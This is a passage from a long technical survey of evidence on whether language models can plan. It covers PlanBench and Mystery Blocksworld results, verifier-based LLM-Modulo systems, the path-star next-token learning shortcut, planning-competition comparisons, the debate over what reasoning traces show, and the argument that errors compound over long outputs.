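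That exchange took place about three months before the post appeared, and by then the example was out of date. A colleague's paid version found all seven by writing a short program, and it also solved the puzzle when asked to use logic. A commenter got the right answer from GPT-5.2 Thinking. Another compared using a model without reasoning to making a person answer immediately, on gut feeling. Someone who had proved nontrivial theorems with Claude's help wrote that it had repeatedly confused a disc with an interval the week before.

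People learn to add long before they learn to prove theorems, so they expect anyone who can prove theorems to add reliably. Bie and colleagues point out that language models do not follow this order. Some of the 2025 models in their addition tests were at times more accurate on longer numbers than on shorter ones, and a few often gave answers that were far too long, occasionally by thousands of digits. Bie and colleagues doubt that fixing such weaknesses one by one, as people discover them, will produce a reliable general system. By October 2026, the best models in Mohsenvand's comparison made errors only on sums of 300 digits or more.

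## The claim that language models cannot plan, and its first tests

Each step of a plan, like each step of a proof, must be valid given the steps before it, and a program can check this. Planning researchers had written such programs long before language models existed, so Kambhampati's group could use them to test his claim that the models do not plan, rather than rely on anyone's impression of the models' answers.

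### What a plan is

A planning problem has an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. A state is a list of the facts that are true at one moment, such as "block C is on block A". Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. A plan is valid if every action's preconditions are true when it is carried out and the goal is met at the end. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) defines a plan as optimal if no other plan has a lower cost. Finding any valid plan is called satisficing planning, and finding a shortest or lowest-cost one is called optimal planning.

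The standard example is Blocksworld, which consists of a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table or unstack it from another block, but only if the block is clear, meaning that nothing is on top of it. The hand can then put the block on the table or stack it on another clear block.

If block C is on block A, and blocks A and B are on the table, six actions are enough to get A onto B and B onto C.

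| Action | What must be true first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack C from A | C is on A and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds C, A is clear |
| Put down C | The hand holds C | C is on the table |
| Pick up B | B is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds B |
| Stack B on C | The hand holds B, C is clear | B is on C |
| Pick up A | A is on the table and clear, the hand is empty | The hand holds A |
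| Stack A on B | The hand holds A, B is clear | A is on B, B is on C |

Once C is on the table, A and B are both clear. Stacking A on B immediately achieves half of the goal, but a plan that continues with "pick up B" then fails because A is on top of B. The hand has to take A off again, which makes the plan ten actions long. If the hand instead starts with the other half of the goal and stacks B on C right away, A ends up at the bottom because C is still on it. Planning researchers call this problem the Sussman anomaly. In the slides of a talk, *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) notes that language models failed even this problem.

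Finding a plan that works in Blocksworld is easy for any number of blocks, because a planner can put them all on the table and then build the goal from the bottom up. According to Kambhampati's slides, this never takes more than twice as many actions as the shortest plan. Finding a shortest plan is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P equals NP, which most complexity theorists doubt. The hard part is choosing which blocks to set aside when several stacks are in each other's way.

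Planning with arbitrary actions is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory and unlimited time. Twenty true-or-false facts allow about a million states, and in some puzzles, such as the Tower of Hanoi, the length of the shortest plan grows exponentially with the number of pieces.

These results do little to explain why a model would fail with five blocks. Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem implies that a transformer that writes out enough steps could in principle use the table-first method on any number of blocks.

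### Retrieval and search

A planning program searches by trying out actions, working out which states they lead to and abandoning sequences that don't reach the goal. Kambhampati (2024) argues in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* that language models don't do this. He calls what they do "approximate retrieval", because a model rebuilds a likely continuation word by word rather than looking up an exact stored record as a database does. On this view, a model gives a correct plan when the problem resembles text it has learned from.

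*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) adds an argument about time. Checking whether a theorem follows from a set of logical statements can take arbitrarily long, and the search may never end if the theorem doesn't follow. But a language model gives its yes or no as quickly as it would answer any other question, so the paper concludes that it can't be doing the necessary work.

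Like LeCun's objection about a constant number of steps, this argument holds only for a network that answers at once. Kambhampati and colleagues anticipate the reply that a model can write out its working, and say that prompting or training it to work step by step changes the original task. This is a fair point when a person supplies the steps, but a weaker one when the model produces them unprompted, as reasoning models began to do later that year.

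Kambhampati also explained why other researchers had reported that models could plan. Planning requires knowledge of the available actions and the ability to combine them so that none undoes another. Models have plenty of the knowledge, and a wedding plan requires little else. Because nobody checks such a plan with a validator, it can look sound and still fail when carried out.

A correct answer does not show how the model found it. In Communications of the ACM, Kambhampati compares this to asking job candidates why manhole covers are round. The first candidates' answers may have revealed something about them, but a good answer now mostly shows that the candidate has practised on old interview questions. Kambhampati's group therefore looked for a way to make remembered text less useful without changing the planning problem.

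### GPT-4 on PlanBench

PlanBench generates planning problems in a formal language and translates them into English. The prompt lists the actions and their rules, usually with one solved example. Software then translates the model's plan back into the formal language, and VAL, a plan validator, checks it. The main test set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Valmeekam and colleagues also made versions that rename the actions and conditions. In Mystery Blocksworld, "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Another version uses random strings of letters and digits as names. A conventional planner treats all three versions as the same problem.

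Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, report how many of the 600 problems GPT-4 solved:

| Names | No example | One example | One example with every state written out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 210 | 206 | 214 |
| Misleading | 1 | 26 | 54 |
| Random | 0 | 12 | not tested |

GPT-4 did much better than GPT-3, which solved 6 problems with ordinary names, but much worse than people. Of 50 participants given one problem each, 39 found a valid plan, and 35 of those plans were optimal, although nobody had asked for optimal plans. In a smaller study described in Kambhampati's slides, all five participants, who were offered a $15 bonus for success, solved a problem with misleading names.

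The fall from about 35% to almost nothing is strong evidence that GPT-4 depended on familiar words. Misleading names might also confuse a system that can plan, but GPT-4 did no better with random names, which aren't misleading. In a later test, the group included a full translation back to ordinary blocks in the prompt, and GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems. It could translate well and solve a third of the ordinary problems, so it should have done much better if it could reliably combine the two.

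A lack of search less clearly explains the failures on ordinary Blocksworld. PlanBench also contains a task that requires no search, in which the model reads a state and a list of valid actions and has to give the resulting state. GPT-4 got 31.8% of these right. A model that loses track of where the blocks are will write bad plans even if it chooses sensibly among its options.

Valmeekam and colleagues also rechecked GPT-4's plans under looser rules, in which actions had no preconditions and never made a fact false. About 39% of the plans still did not reach the goal, so conflicts between actions, which Kambhampati emphasises, explain only some of the errors.

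One of GPT-4's successes was a valid plan but not the shortest one. The red block was on the blue block, the yellow block was on the orange block, and the goal was to have orange on red. GPT-4 put yellow on the table, unnecessarily took red off blue, and then stacked orange on red. It used six actions when four were enough.

Further training on 1,000 solved problems raised GPT-3's score to 122 out of 600. Kambhampati accepted that more training might improve the score, but he said it would only turn planning into retrieval from memory. If every improvement from training counts as retrieval, no score on familiar kinds of problem could refute him. The renamed problems can test his claim, because if he is right, models should keep failing them.

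### Pairing a model with a verifier

Kambhampati recommends pairing a language model with an outside verifier, in a setup called LLM-Modulo. If a plan fails the verifier's check, it goes back to the model with a message such as "try again" or a list of unmet preconditions, and the model writes another. Every plan that passes is correct as long as the verifier and its description of the actions are correct, but the system produces a plan only if the model eventually suggests a good one.

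Valmeekam and colleagues tried this on problems that GPT-4 had failed to solve, with VAL as the verifier and at most 15 rounds of feedback. GPT-4 then solved 41 of 50 Blocksworld problems and 35 of 50 in Logistics, where trucks and aeroplanes deliver packages. When the problems used misleading names, it solved only 5 of 50.

The feedback may not have been the main reason for the improvement. Kambhampati's slides report that the level of detail in the criticism made little difference, and that sampling many answers and keeping one that passed a sound verifier worked better than having the model criticise its own answers. GPT-4 was poor at checking plans and was right 58.6% of the time on PlanBench's verification task.

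GPT-4's faulty plans were also useful as a starting point for LPG, a planner that repairs a draft until it works. On ordinary Blocksworld, LPG needed 8.9 search steps on average when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 from an empty plan and about 20 from a random one. When the problems used misleading names, GPT-4's plan was no longer a better start than an empty one.

Kambhampati and colleagues concede that a dedicated planner, where one exists, needs far less computation. They think LLM-Modulo is more useful for problems that nobody has fully formalised, such as planning a trip from a request in everyday language. On one travel benchmark, they report a sixfold improvement, although the best earlier methods had a success rate of only 0.7% with GPT-3.5.

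### Whether next-token training can teach a model to look ahead

Kambhampati's evidence came from finished commercial models, whereas Bachmann and Nagarajan's argument in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024) concerns how models learn. During ordinary training, a model does not read its own output. It learns to predict the fifth token of an answer, for example, from the correct first four. They argue that this method, called teacher forcing, can prevent a model from learning to plan at all, so that it goes wrong at the very start of an answer rather than through accumulated mistakes.

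Their test uses a path-star graph, in which several separate paths lead out from a central point. For example, the paths might be 4→7→2→8 and 4→9→1→5. The model receives the six links in random order, then the start, 4, and the goal, 5. It has to write 4, 9, 1, 5. The only hard token is the 9, since both 7 and 9 follow 4. The simplest way to choose is to work backwards from the goal, because 5 comes only from 1, 1 only from 9, and 9 only from 4.

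Under teacher forcing, the model can learn most of the answer without doing this. When it has to predict the 1, the correct 9 is already in its input, and it only has to find the link that starts with 9. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from people nearby.

Once the model has learned the cheat, it learns nothing more from the later tokens, and only the first choice can still train it to search backward. But learning part of that search does not improve its predictions. If each of *l* steps could use any of *k* operations, there are *kˡ* combinations (100,000 for ten operations and five steps), and only the right one reliably gives the right token. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that learning then takes exponential time, under assumptions that amount to trying the combinations blindly.

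Bachmann and Nagarajan trained a small transformer, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which has a different architecture) on 200,000 graphs. All three learned the training examples perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time. When given a random first step, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal, as would be expected if they had learned the cheat.

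Two changes to training helped. One was to train the models to write the path backwards, from the goal to the start, which removes the difficult choice. Even networks trained from scratch could then solve the task. As with reversed digits in addition, the same network succeeds when each token depends only on the text before it. The other change was to replace the correct answer in the input with meaningless tokens, so that the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. This worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the models could not learn even the training examples.

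Other researchers have since found more ways around the problem. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) shows that a two-layer transformer trained to predict two tokens at a time learns to reason backwards from the goal. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) also trains the network to predict its own next internal state, and reports close to 100% accuracy on every shape of path-star graph tested.

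*Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks* (2026) reports that a standard transformer can also learn the task perfectly with next-token training alone, if it is trained to predict the description of the graph as well as the answer. This takes a great deal of data, and for some graphs even that was not enough. The failure therefore depends on what the network is trained to predict. It also depends on the network having to choose the first step without writing any working. A model that writes out the path backwards before answering does not have to make that difficult first prediction.

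### OpenAI's o1

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. Within a week, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) tested them on PlanBench in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*. The best model without reasoning training at the time, LLaMA 3.1 405B, solved 62.6% of the ordinary Blocksworld problems, but no model without that training reached 5% when the problems used misleading names.

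| Test | o1-preview | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% | 56.6% |
| Misleading names | 52.8% | 19.1% |
| Random names | 37.3% | not reported |
| Ordinary names, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% | not reported |

The result with random names matters most for the retrieval argument. Valmeekam and colleagues generated the strings for this test, so o1-preview could not have seen these problems in its training data. Earlier models had scored zero. But o1-preview still did much worse with random names than with ordinary ones, so familiar words still helped it a lot.

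The larger problems needed at least 20 actions, and most of those that o1-preview solved needed fewer than 28, possibly because of a limit on how much it could write. On problems with misleading names, its hidden reasoning grew with the length of the shortest plan and then levelled off, and Valmeekam and colleagues suspected that OpenAI had capped it. Up to that point, o1-preview spent more computation on problems that needed more steps, which is evidence against the argument from constant time.

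They also changed the goals of 100 problems to make them impossible, for example by requiring both C on D and D on C. The model identified only 27 as impossible, wrote a full plan for 54, and returned an empty plan without explanation for the rest. With random names, it identified 16% of the impossible problems and wrongly labelled 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible. It sometimes gave reasons for its mistakes, as in one answer that counted A as being on C because A was on B and B was on C.

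Running o1-preview on 100 problems cost $42.12, compared with $1.80 for GPT-4, and o1-preview took about 40 seconds on each ordinary problem. Fast Downward, a conventional planner, solved all 600 problems on a personal computer in about a quarter of a second each and guaranteed that its plans were correct. *A Systematic Evaluation of the Planning and Scheduling Abilities* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, adds that other ways of spending the same money on computation could do just as well, and that o1 improved further as part of a larger system.

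Valmeekam and colleagues revised their claim. They still described earlier language models as approximate retrievers, but wrote that o1 seemed to be trained as an "approximate reasoner". They put it in a new category, the large reasoning model, and called it "fundamentally different in nature" from earlier models. OpenAI had not disclosed how o1 worked, so this distinction rested partly on a guess. They thought the model might run some extra search procedure while answering.

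DeepSeek's R1, an ordinary autoregressive model with public weights, makes that explanation less necessary. On the group's leaderboard, *LLMs and Planning*, it solved 99.1% of the ordinary problems and 53.6% of the larger ones, more than o1-preview on both. It solved only 25.8% of the problems with random names.

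## What recent models can and cannot plan

The 2024 tests of o1-preview used small PlanBench problems. Recent models solve much larger ones, and the best now perform about as well as dedicated planning programs when any valid plan is acceptable. Their results still depend on how the problem is written and how much reasoning they are allowed to write out, and they are much less reliable at finding the shortest plan.

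### New problems from a planning competition

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) used 360 newly generated problems, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld problems had up to 477 blocks, compared with five in PlanBench's main set.

Each model received the rules and the problem in PDDL, the standard formal language for planning, along with two solved examples from other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt per problem and no tools, and VAL checked its plan. For comparison, three planning programs each had 30 minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory per problem. LAMA, the usual baseline in such studies, solved 204 problems. DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, which had both won tracks of the 2023 competition, solved 227 and 234.

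| Domain (45 problems each) | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, random names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld: rearrange stacks of blocks | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack: make and serve sandwiches, some for children with allergies | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile: paint a pattern on a floor with robots | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic: take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
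| Rovers: collect samples and send back data | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban: push boxes onto marked squares | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner: collect spanners and tighten nuts | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport: deliver packages by vehicle | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| Total (360) | 234 | 245 | 231 | 205 | 152 |

GPT-3.5 solved no problems with either ordinary or random names. GPT-4.1 solved 20 with ordinary names and none with random ones. Most of the progress within OpenAI's series therefore came with GPT-5, which OpenAI had trained to reason.

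Gemini's lead over Scorpion Maidu, the best planner, comes from Childsnack and Spanner, where long plans repeat the same few actions. Gemini solved 89 of those 90 problems and the planner solved 53. On the other six kinds of problem, the planner solved 181 and Gemini 156. Gemini did worst in Sokoban and Rovers. In Sokoban the player can push boxes but not pull them, so one careless push can make a problem unsolvable. In Miconic, taking the passengers one at a time always works. The models probably failed on its largest problems, which have 470 passengers, because the plans were so long.

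With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer problems, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer. A model may still recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure, and in the visible part of its reasoning Gemini regularly identified Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport, but never the other four domains. Its score fell by seven problems in each group, though it should have fallen much further in the domains it did not identify if recognition explained its success. The visible text may be only a summary of the model's reasoning, so Gemini could have recognised more than it shows, but the result is still hard to reconcile with the view that models only retrieve plans for problems they have seen.

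Several of the valid plans had more than 200 steps, and one of GPT-5's, in Miconic, had 1,729. The language models needed far more computing power than the planners, which ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 problems, needs more than 1,000 gigabytes of graphics memory to run. With random names, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens.

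### A study that found few executable actions

Researchers at King's College London reached almost the opposite conclusion with models they ran between June and September 2026. The current version of *How Far Are LLMs from Symbolic Planners?* (Armony, Meroño-Peñuela and Canal, 2025) reports that plans averaged only 3.55 executable actions before something went wrong, although the shortest valid plans averaged 9.47. In 58.3% of the invalid plans, the first action broke the rules. The researchers found no clear evidence that the models derived their plans logically or kept track of the state.

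These averages combine eight models, five sets of 100 small problems and four kinds of prompt. The four small open models, with 8 to 26 billion parameters, produced valid plans between 5% and 11% of the time. The four commercial models ranged from 41% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 54% for Claude Opus 4.8. The prompt made an even larger difference, for example with two of the commercial models.

| Prompt | All models and problems | Gemini 3.1 Pro, larger Blocksworld set | GPT 6 Sol, Satellite |
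|---|---|---|---|
| PDDL, one example | 58% | 100% | 100% |
| English, with the state tracked after each action | 39% | 100% | 11% |
| English, one example | 23% | 0% | 34% |
| English, no example | 16% | 0% | 10% |

The zeros for Blocksworld are suspicious. With the two plain English prompts, none of the eight models solved a single problem in the larger set, though o1-preview had solved nearly all of PlanBench's ordinary Blocksworld problems in English two years earlier. Given one example, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro also got identical scores on every measure, including how many changes their plans needed. Three models from different companies are unlikely to fail in the same way. The results would look like this if the software marked the answers against a different problem from the one in the prompt.

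Other plans seem to have been cut short. On Blocksworld problems with only three blocks, 34% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's plans were valid when it was given an English prompt with one example. Yet every action it wrote was correct and in the right place, so the failed plans had simply stopped too early. Armony and colleagues also discarded 5,479 of the 16,000 expected plans because the model produced nothing, ran out of time or wrote something the software could not read. They report a limit on thinking only for the open models, which had 4,096 tokens with the state-tracking prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used sixteen times as many on the competition problems.

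The two studies mostly agree where they can be compared directly. Given PDDL, Gemini 3.1 Pro produced valid plans at least 99% of the time in four of the five King's College sets. The low averages therefore come largely from small models, English prompts and probable faults in the test, but some failures look real. Even with PDDL, Claude Opus 4.8 solved only 50% of the Logistics problems and 65% of the lift problems. In Satellite, which involves pointing instruments and taking images, GPT 6 Sol's plans from English prompts almost always obeyed the rules but usually did not reach the goal.

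Armony and colleagues also tried to repair invalid plans by moving the actions along or consistently swapping object names. If a model copies the solution to a similar problem, such changes should often make the plan valid. For Logistics and three-block problems that need two actions, these repairs raised the success rate by 27.6% for the 2025 models but only 11.1% for the 2026 models. For problems that need six actions, the gains were 13.5% and zero, respectively. Copying with the wrong names therefore seems to explain fewer of the newer models' errors.

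### Separate planning skills

*ACPBench Hard* (Kokel, Katz and colleagues at IBM, 2025) tests eight planning tasks separately, because a score for whole plans does not show which part of planning went wrong. Its questions come from 13 domains. One task is to say what an action changes. If package p3 and truck t1 are both at location l1-0, loading the package makes "p3 is in t1" true and "p3 is at l1-0" false. Other tasks are to list every action possible in a given state, find the first impossible action in a plan, remove unnecessary actions, and name a fact that must become true at some point in every valid plan. The hardest task in theory is to choose a next action that brings the goal closer, because a model that always did this correctly would produce a shortest plan.

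The best reasoning model tested, o1-preview, got 89% right on the effects of actions and 80% on the next action, but no more than 66% on any other task. Most models without reasoning training scored below 65% on most tasks. The models were also poor at listing the possible actions, which Kokel and colleagues regard as the most basic skill.

An answer to that task counts as wrong if it misses even one action. A conventional planner needs the full list because it searches through the alternatives, but a model that follows a good strategy can write a valid plan without it. The tests are therefore better evidence of whether a model could work as part of a planner than of whether it can plan by itself. The models tested are also old by now, although IBM reports that the newer GPT-OSS-120B still struggled with the open-ended questions while doing reasonably well on the multiple-choice ones.

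In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) removed almost all the choices from Sokoban. The player stands at one end of a straight corridor, with the target square at the other end and a single box between them. The only sensible plan is to keep moving in the same direction, so the model just has to write the right number of moves. The corridors were 5 to 100 squares long and ran in four directions. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-OSS-120B could each write up to 32,768 tokens, including their reasoning. Accuracy fell steadily once the solution needed more than about 25 moves, and on long corridors the models often repeated the same move or thought until they ran out of tokens.

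Monti and colleagues interpret this as a limit on planning ahead, but they also suspect that the models miscounted the squares. Another of their experiments supports the miscounting explanation. They gave GPT-5-mini a conventional planner, so that it only had to describe the corridor in PDDL, and accuracy improved only modestly. The descriptions contained syntax errors in only 7 of 320 runs, but many gave the corridor the wrong length, so the planner produced correct plans for the wrong corridor. Models that write valid plans of several hundred steps evidently have no general limit of 25 moves. The competition problems list every location by name, whereas a model has to count the squares in a corridor drawn in text characters.

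### Shortest plans

The competition results count any valid plan, even if it is much longer than necessary. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests models on purpose-built Blocksworld problems whose shortest plans can be calculated. The model has to dig certain target blocks out of tall towers and stack them on each other. Each block above a target takes two actions to remove, and each target except the bottom one takes two actions to stack. In the smallest problem of the paper's mixed set, one target has seven blocks on top of it and the other has three, so the shortest plan has 2 × 7 + 2 × 3 + 2 = 22 actions.

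They gave Gemini 3 Pro the rules in PDDL and one solved example.

| Problem set | Problems | Valid plans | Shortest plans | Valid plans by LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target in ever higher towers | 48 | 13 | 13 | 2 |
| One target in each of ever more towers | 43 | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Height, number of towers and targets all growing | 33 | 16 | 16 | 7 |
| Two targets in each tower | 50 | 18 | 5 | 10 |

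Over all 174 problems, the model found a valid plan for 61 and a shortest plan for 43. LAMA and a planner that guarantees shortest plans did worse, but they had only 60 seconds per problem, whereas Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes. Bohnet and colleagues emphasise that the model followed the theoretical optimum almost perfectly, which is true of the problems it solved in two of the four sets. Its longest plan in those two sets had 619 actions.

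The problems are also unusually easy to solve optimally. When each tower contains one target, a planner can clear the targets one at a time without wasting a move. With two targets per tower, the shortest plan required putting some blocks directly onto the new tower while digging, and most of Gemini's valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. Corrêa and colleagues, who are optimistic about language models, write that conventional planners keep a decisive advantage in optimal planning.

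### How models arrive at a plan

Gemini's visible reasoning in the Blocksworld studies resembles a procedure. On the competition problems, it often used the table-first method. On the problem with the 22-action plan, it traced which blocks lay above each target, listed them from the top down, and wrote the actions to remove them. The problem statement gives the blocks' positions in scrambled order, so finding the right tower is much like choosing the first step in a path-star graph, a task Bachmann and Nagarajan's models failed when they did not write out their working.

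The number of reasoning tokens Gemini 3 Pro used supports this account. When it succeeded, it used about 47 per step of the shortest plan, whether the plan had 50 steps or several hundred. At that rate, a model would reach the 2,048-token output limit in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (2026) after about 43 steps, before writing any of the plan. Bohnet and colleagues also rewrote the problems as operations on an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks or towers. Gemini still found 14 shortest plans in the mixed set, against 16 in the ordinary version, so it was not relying only on words like "unstack".

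Networks can also look ahead without writing anything down. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) showed this for rhymes. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". Activity patterns representing "rabbit" were already present at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these patterns, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. When they added the pattern for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

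Changing the internal pattern changed the whole line, so the end word was influencing the words before it. A network trained to predict the next token can therefore choose a target several words ahead and write towards it, which is evidence against the claim that such models only consider the next word. But picking a rhyme is much simpler than arranging dozens of actions that can undo one another, and the experiment is not evidence that the network could do that in a single pass.

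### What remains of Kambhampati's objections

Kambhampati no longer disputes that reasoning models solve hard problems. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he said of OpenAI's unit-distance proof, "We are in wondrous times." His objection to the cost of using reasoning models for planning still holds when someone has already written the problem in PDDL.

A model also cannot guarantee that its plan is valid, or that it will find a plan if one exists. A validator can catch invalid plans, but it cannot ensure that the model finds a valid one, and a model's failure to find a plan does not prove that the problem is impossible. Some conventional planners can prove that a problem is impossible or that a plan is the shortest, though on large problems they may run out of time or memory first.

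The most active dispute is over what the written reasoning means. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) ask researchers to stop calling it a "reasoning trace" or "thinking". They accept that writing these tokens improves the answers, but they object to reading the text as an account of how the model found the answer, since training usually rewards only the answer. When DeepSeek-R1 writes "aha", for example, the only change for the next forward pass is one more token in the context. They also argue that a longer text does not show that the problem was harder for the model.

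Quanta Magazine describes the experiments behind this view. Kambhampati's group replaced a model's correct traces with wrong or irrelevant ones, and its performance on a formal reasoning task did not fall. A model trained only on correct traces still sometimes wrote an invalid trace followed by a correct solution. In other research, between 30% and 60% of the steps written by open reasoning models had hardly any effect on their answers to mathematics questions. Kambhampati compares the tokens to mumbling to yourself to jog your memory. He still thinks reasoning models perform a kind of approximate retrieval, somewhere between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching.

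Kambhampati and colleagues think the models improved because reinforcement learning moves the verifier of an LLM-Modulo system into training, so that later attempts are more often right without a check. This is a plausible description of how the models learned to plan, but they could have learned either a store of partial solutions or a procedure this way.

Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects the criticism. He told Quanta that the company's model reasons as a human would, that anyone can read its chain of thought for the unit-distance proof, and that some of the best-known negative results came from a quirk of models that are now obsolete. But OpenAI published only a rewritten summary of that chain of thought, which two experts prepared with the help of another model, so readers cannot use it to determine whether the original text was a faithful record of the model's reasoning.

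In He and colleagues' rearrangement experiments, filler could not replace the intermediate results, which is stronger evidence against the idea that the words hardly matter. Each state in a plan also depends on the one before, so a model that tracks a long plan in writing probably needs much of what it writes. Some sentences in a trace may still be false or unnecessary. The strategies visible in Gemini's reasoning are therefore only moderate evidence of how it plans, but the validator checks the finished plan without using the trace.

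## The argument that errors compound exponentially

In the competition problems, GPT-5 wrote a valid plan with 1,729 actions. If each action had a 1% chance of breaking a rule, and errors could not be corrected, a plan of that length would be valid about once in 35 million attempts. LeCun's best-known argument against autoregressive models applies the same arithmetic to tokens.

LeCun's slides show a tree of all possible token sequences and a tree of the correct answers. In his formula, each new token has a probability *e* of leaving the correct tree, so an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. The half-life, the length at which half of all answers have gone wrong, is roughly 0.69 divided by *e*. If *e* is 1%, the half-life is about 69 tokens, and only 0.004% of 1,000-token answers are correct. If *e* is 0.1%, the half-life is about 693 tokens, and 37% of 1,000-token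 answers are correct, but only 0.005% of 10,000-token answers are. Training can make *e* smaller, but as long as *e* stays above some fixed positive value, the probability of a correct answer still falls towards zero as answers get longer.

Miranda traces the argument to LeCun's paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). However, LeCun's two reasons there why bigger models will not be enough are unrelated to the length of the output. He argues that language models work on tokens, which suit text better than video, and that they cannot search for a good course of action.

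LeCun has acknowledged that the formula assumes errors are independent, which he called "a very strong assumption" in a 2024 interview excerpted in *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*. By September 2025 his slide included the words "assuming independence of errors", according to PPC Land.

In the arithmetic tests, GPT-5 with its reasoning turned up used about 8,749 tokens per multiplication and got 97.8% of the products right. If a single wrong token always spoiled the answer, as the argument assumes, its error rate would have to be about one in 390,000 tokens. The score is compatible with an error rate that low, or with a higher one where many of the wrong tokens don't affect the final answer.

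### Learning by imitation

The worry about accumulating errors is older than large language models. In imitation learning, a program learns a task from recordings of an expert, such as a person driving a car. The simplest method, behaviour cloning, trains the program to do what the expert did in each recorded situation. Good drivers rarely drift onto the verge, so the recordings contain few examples of how to get back onto the road. A program that drifts onto the verge is therefore likely to make more mistakes.

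Suppose the program makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations an expert would be in, and the drive lasts *T* steps. If it always recovers immediately, it makes *T*ε mistakes on average. If it doesn't, a bound Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 allows the total to reach *T*²ε. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the extra factor of *T* to an inability to get back on track.

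For example, suppose ε is 0.1% and the first mistake makes every later step wrong. A drive of 100 steps then contains 4.9 wrong steps on average, and a drive of 200 steps contains 18.8, nearly four times as many. With immediate recovery, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2. The chance of a flawless drive is (1 − ε)ᵀ, as in LeCun's formula. So the quadratic bound, which applies to the average number of wrong steps, and the exponential curve, which gives the chance of making none, can describe the same process.

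One remedy is to let the learner ask the expert what to do in the situations its own actions lead to, as a method called DAgger does. The 2020 paper proves that in the worst case this is no better than behaviour cloning. The worst case involves tasks where mistakes are hardest to recover from, and writing text may not be one of them.

Language models have the same problem because they train on text that people wrote, a method called teacher forcing, but in use they read their own output. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. A commenter quoted in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* gave the example of a model that is analysing a chess game and writes that the queen was captured when it wasn't. Chess books don't contain that kind of mistake, so the model carries on as if the queen were gone, and its moves soon stop making sense. The commenter thought a collection of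 such mistakes with their corrections would solve the problem, but that it would have to be many times bigger than the internet.

In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) showed that teacher forcing is a form of behaviour cloning and applied the bounds *T*ε and *T*²ε to text. They then measured error accumulation in GPT-2 Small by giving it the first 50 tokens of Wikipedia passages and having it continue them up to a length of 512 tokens. They used a GPT-2 model further trained on Wikipedia text as a stand-in for an ideal writer, and measured error as the difference between the probabilities the two models gave to the next token.

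The total error grew faster than the length of the text, and Arora and colleagues describe the growth as nearly quadratic. But when the model always took the most probable token, it accumulated only about 61% more error than it would have without exposure bias, and with ordinary sampling about 39% more. The upper bound would allow hundreds of times more error at these lengths. Exposure bias therefore affected GPT-2, but the model was much closer to recovering from errors immediately than to never recovering. The measure also counts unusual wording as error, even when the sentence is true.

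### Constant and independent errors

According to Miranda, the formula assumes that every position has the same error rate, that errors are independent, and that the model never recovers from an error.

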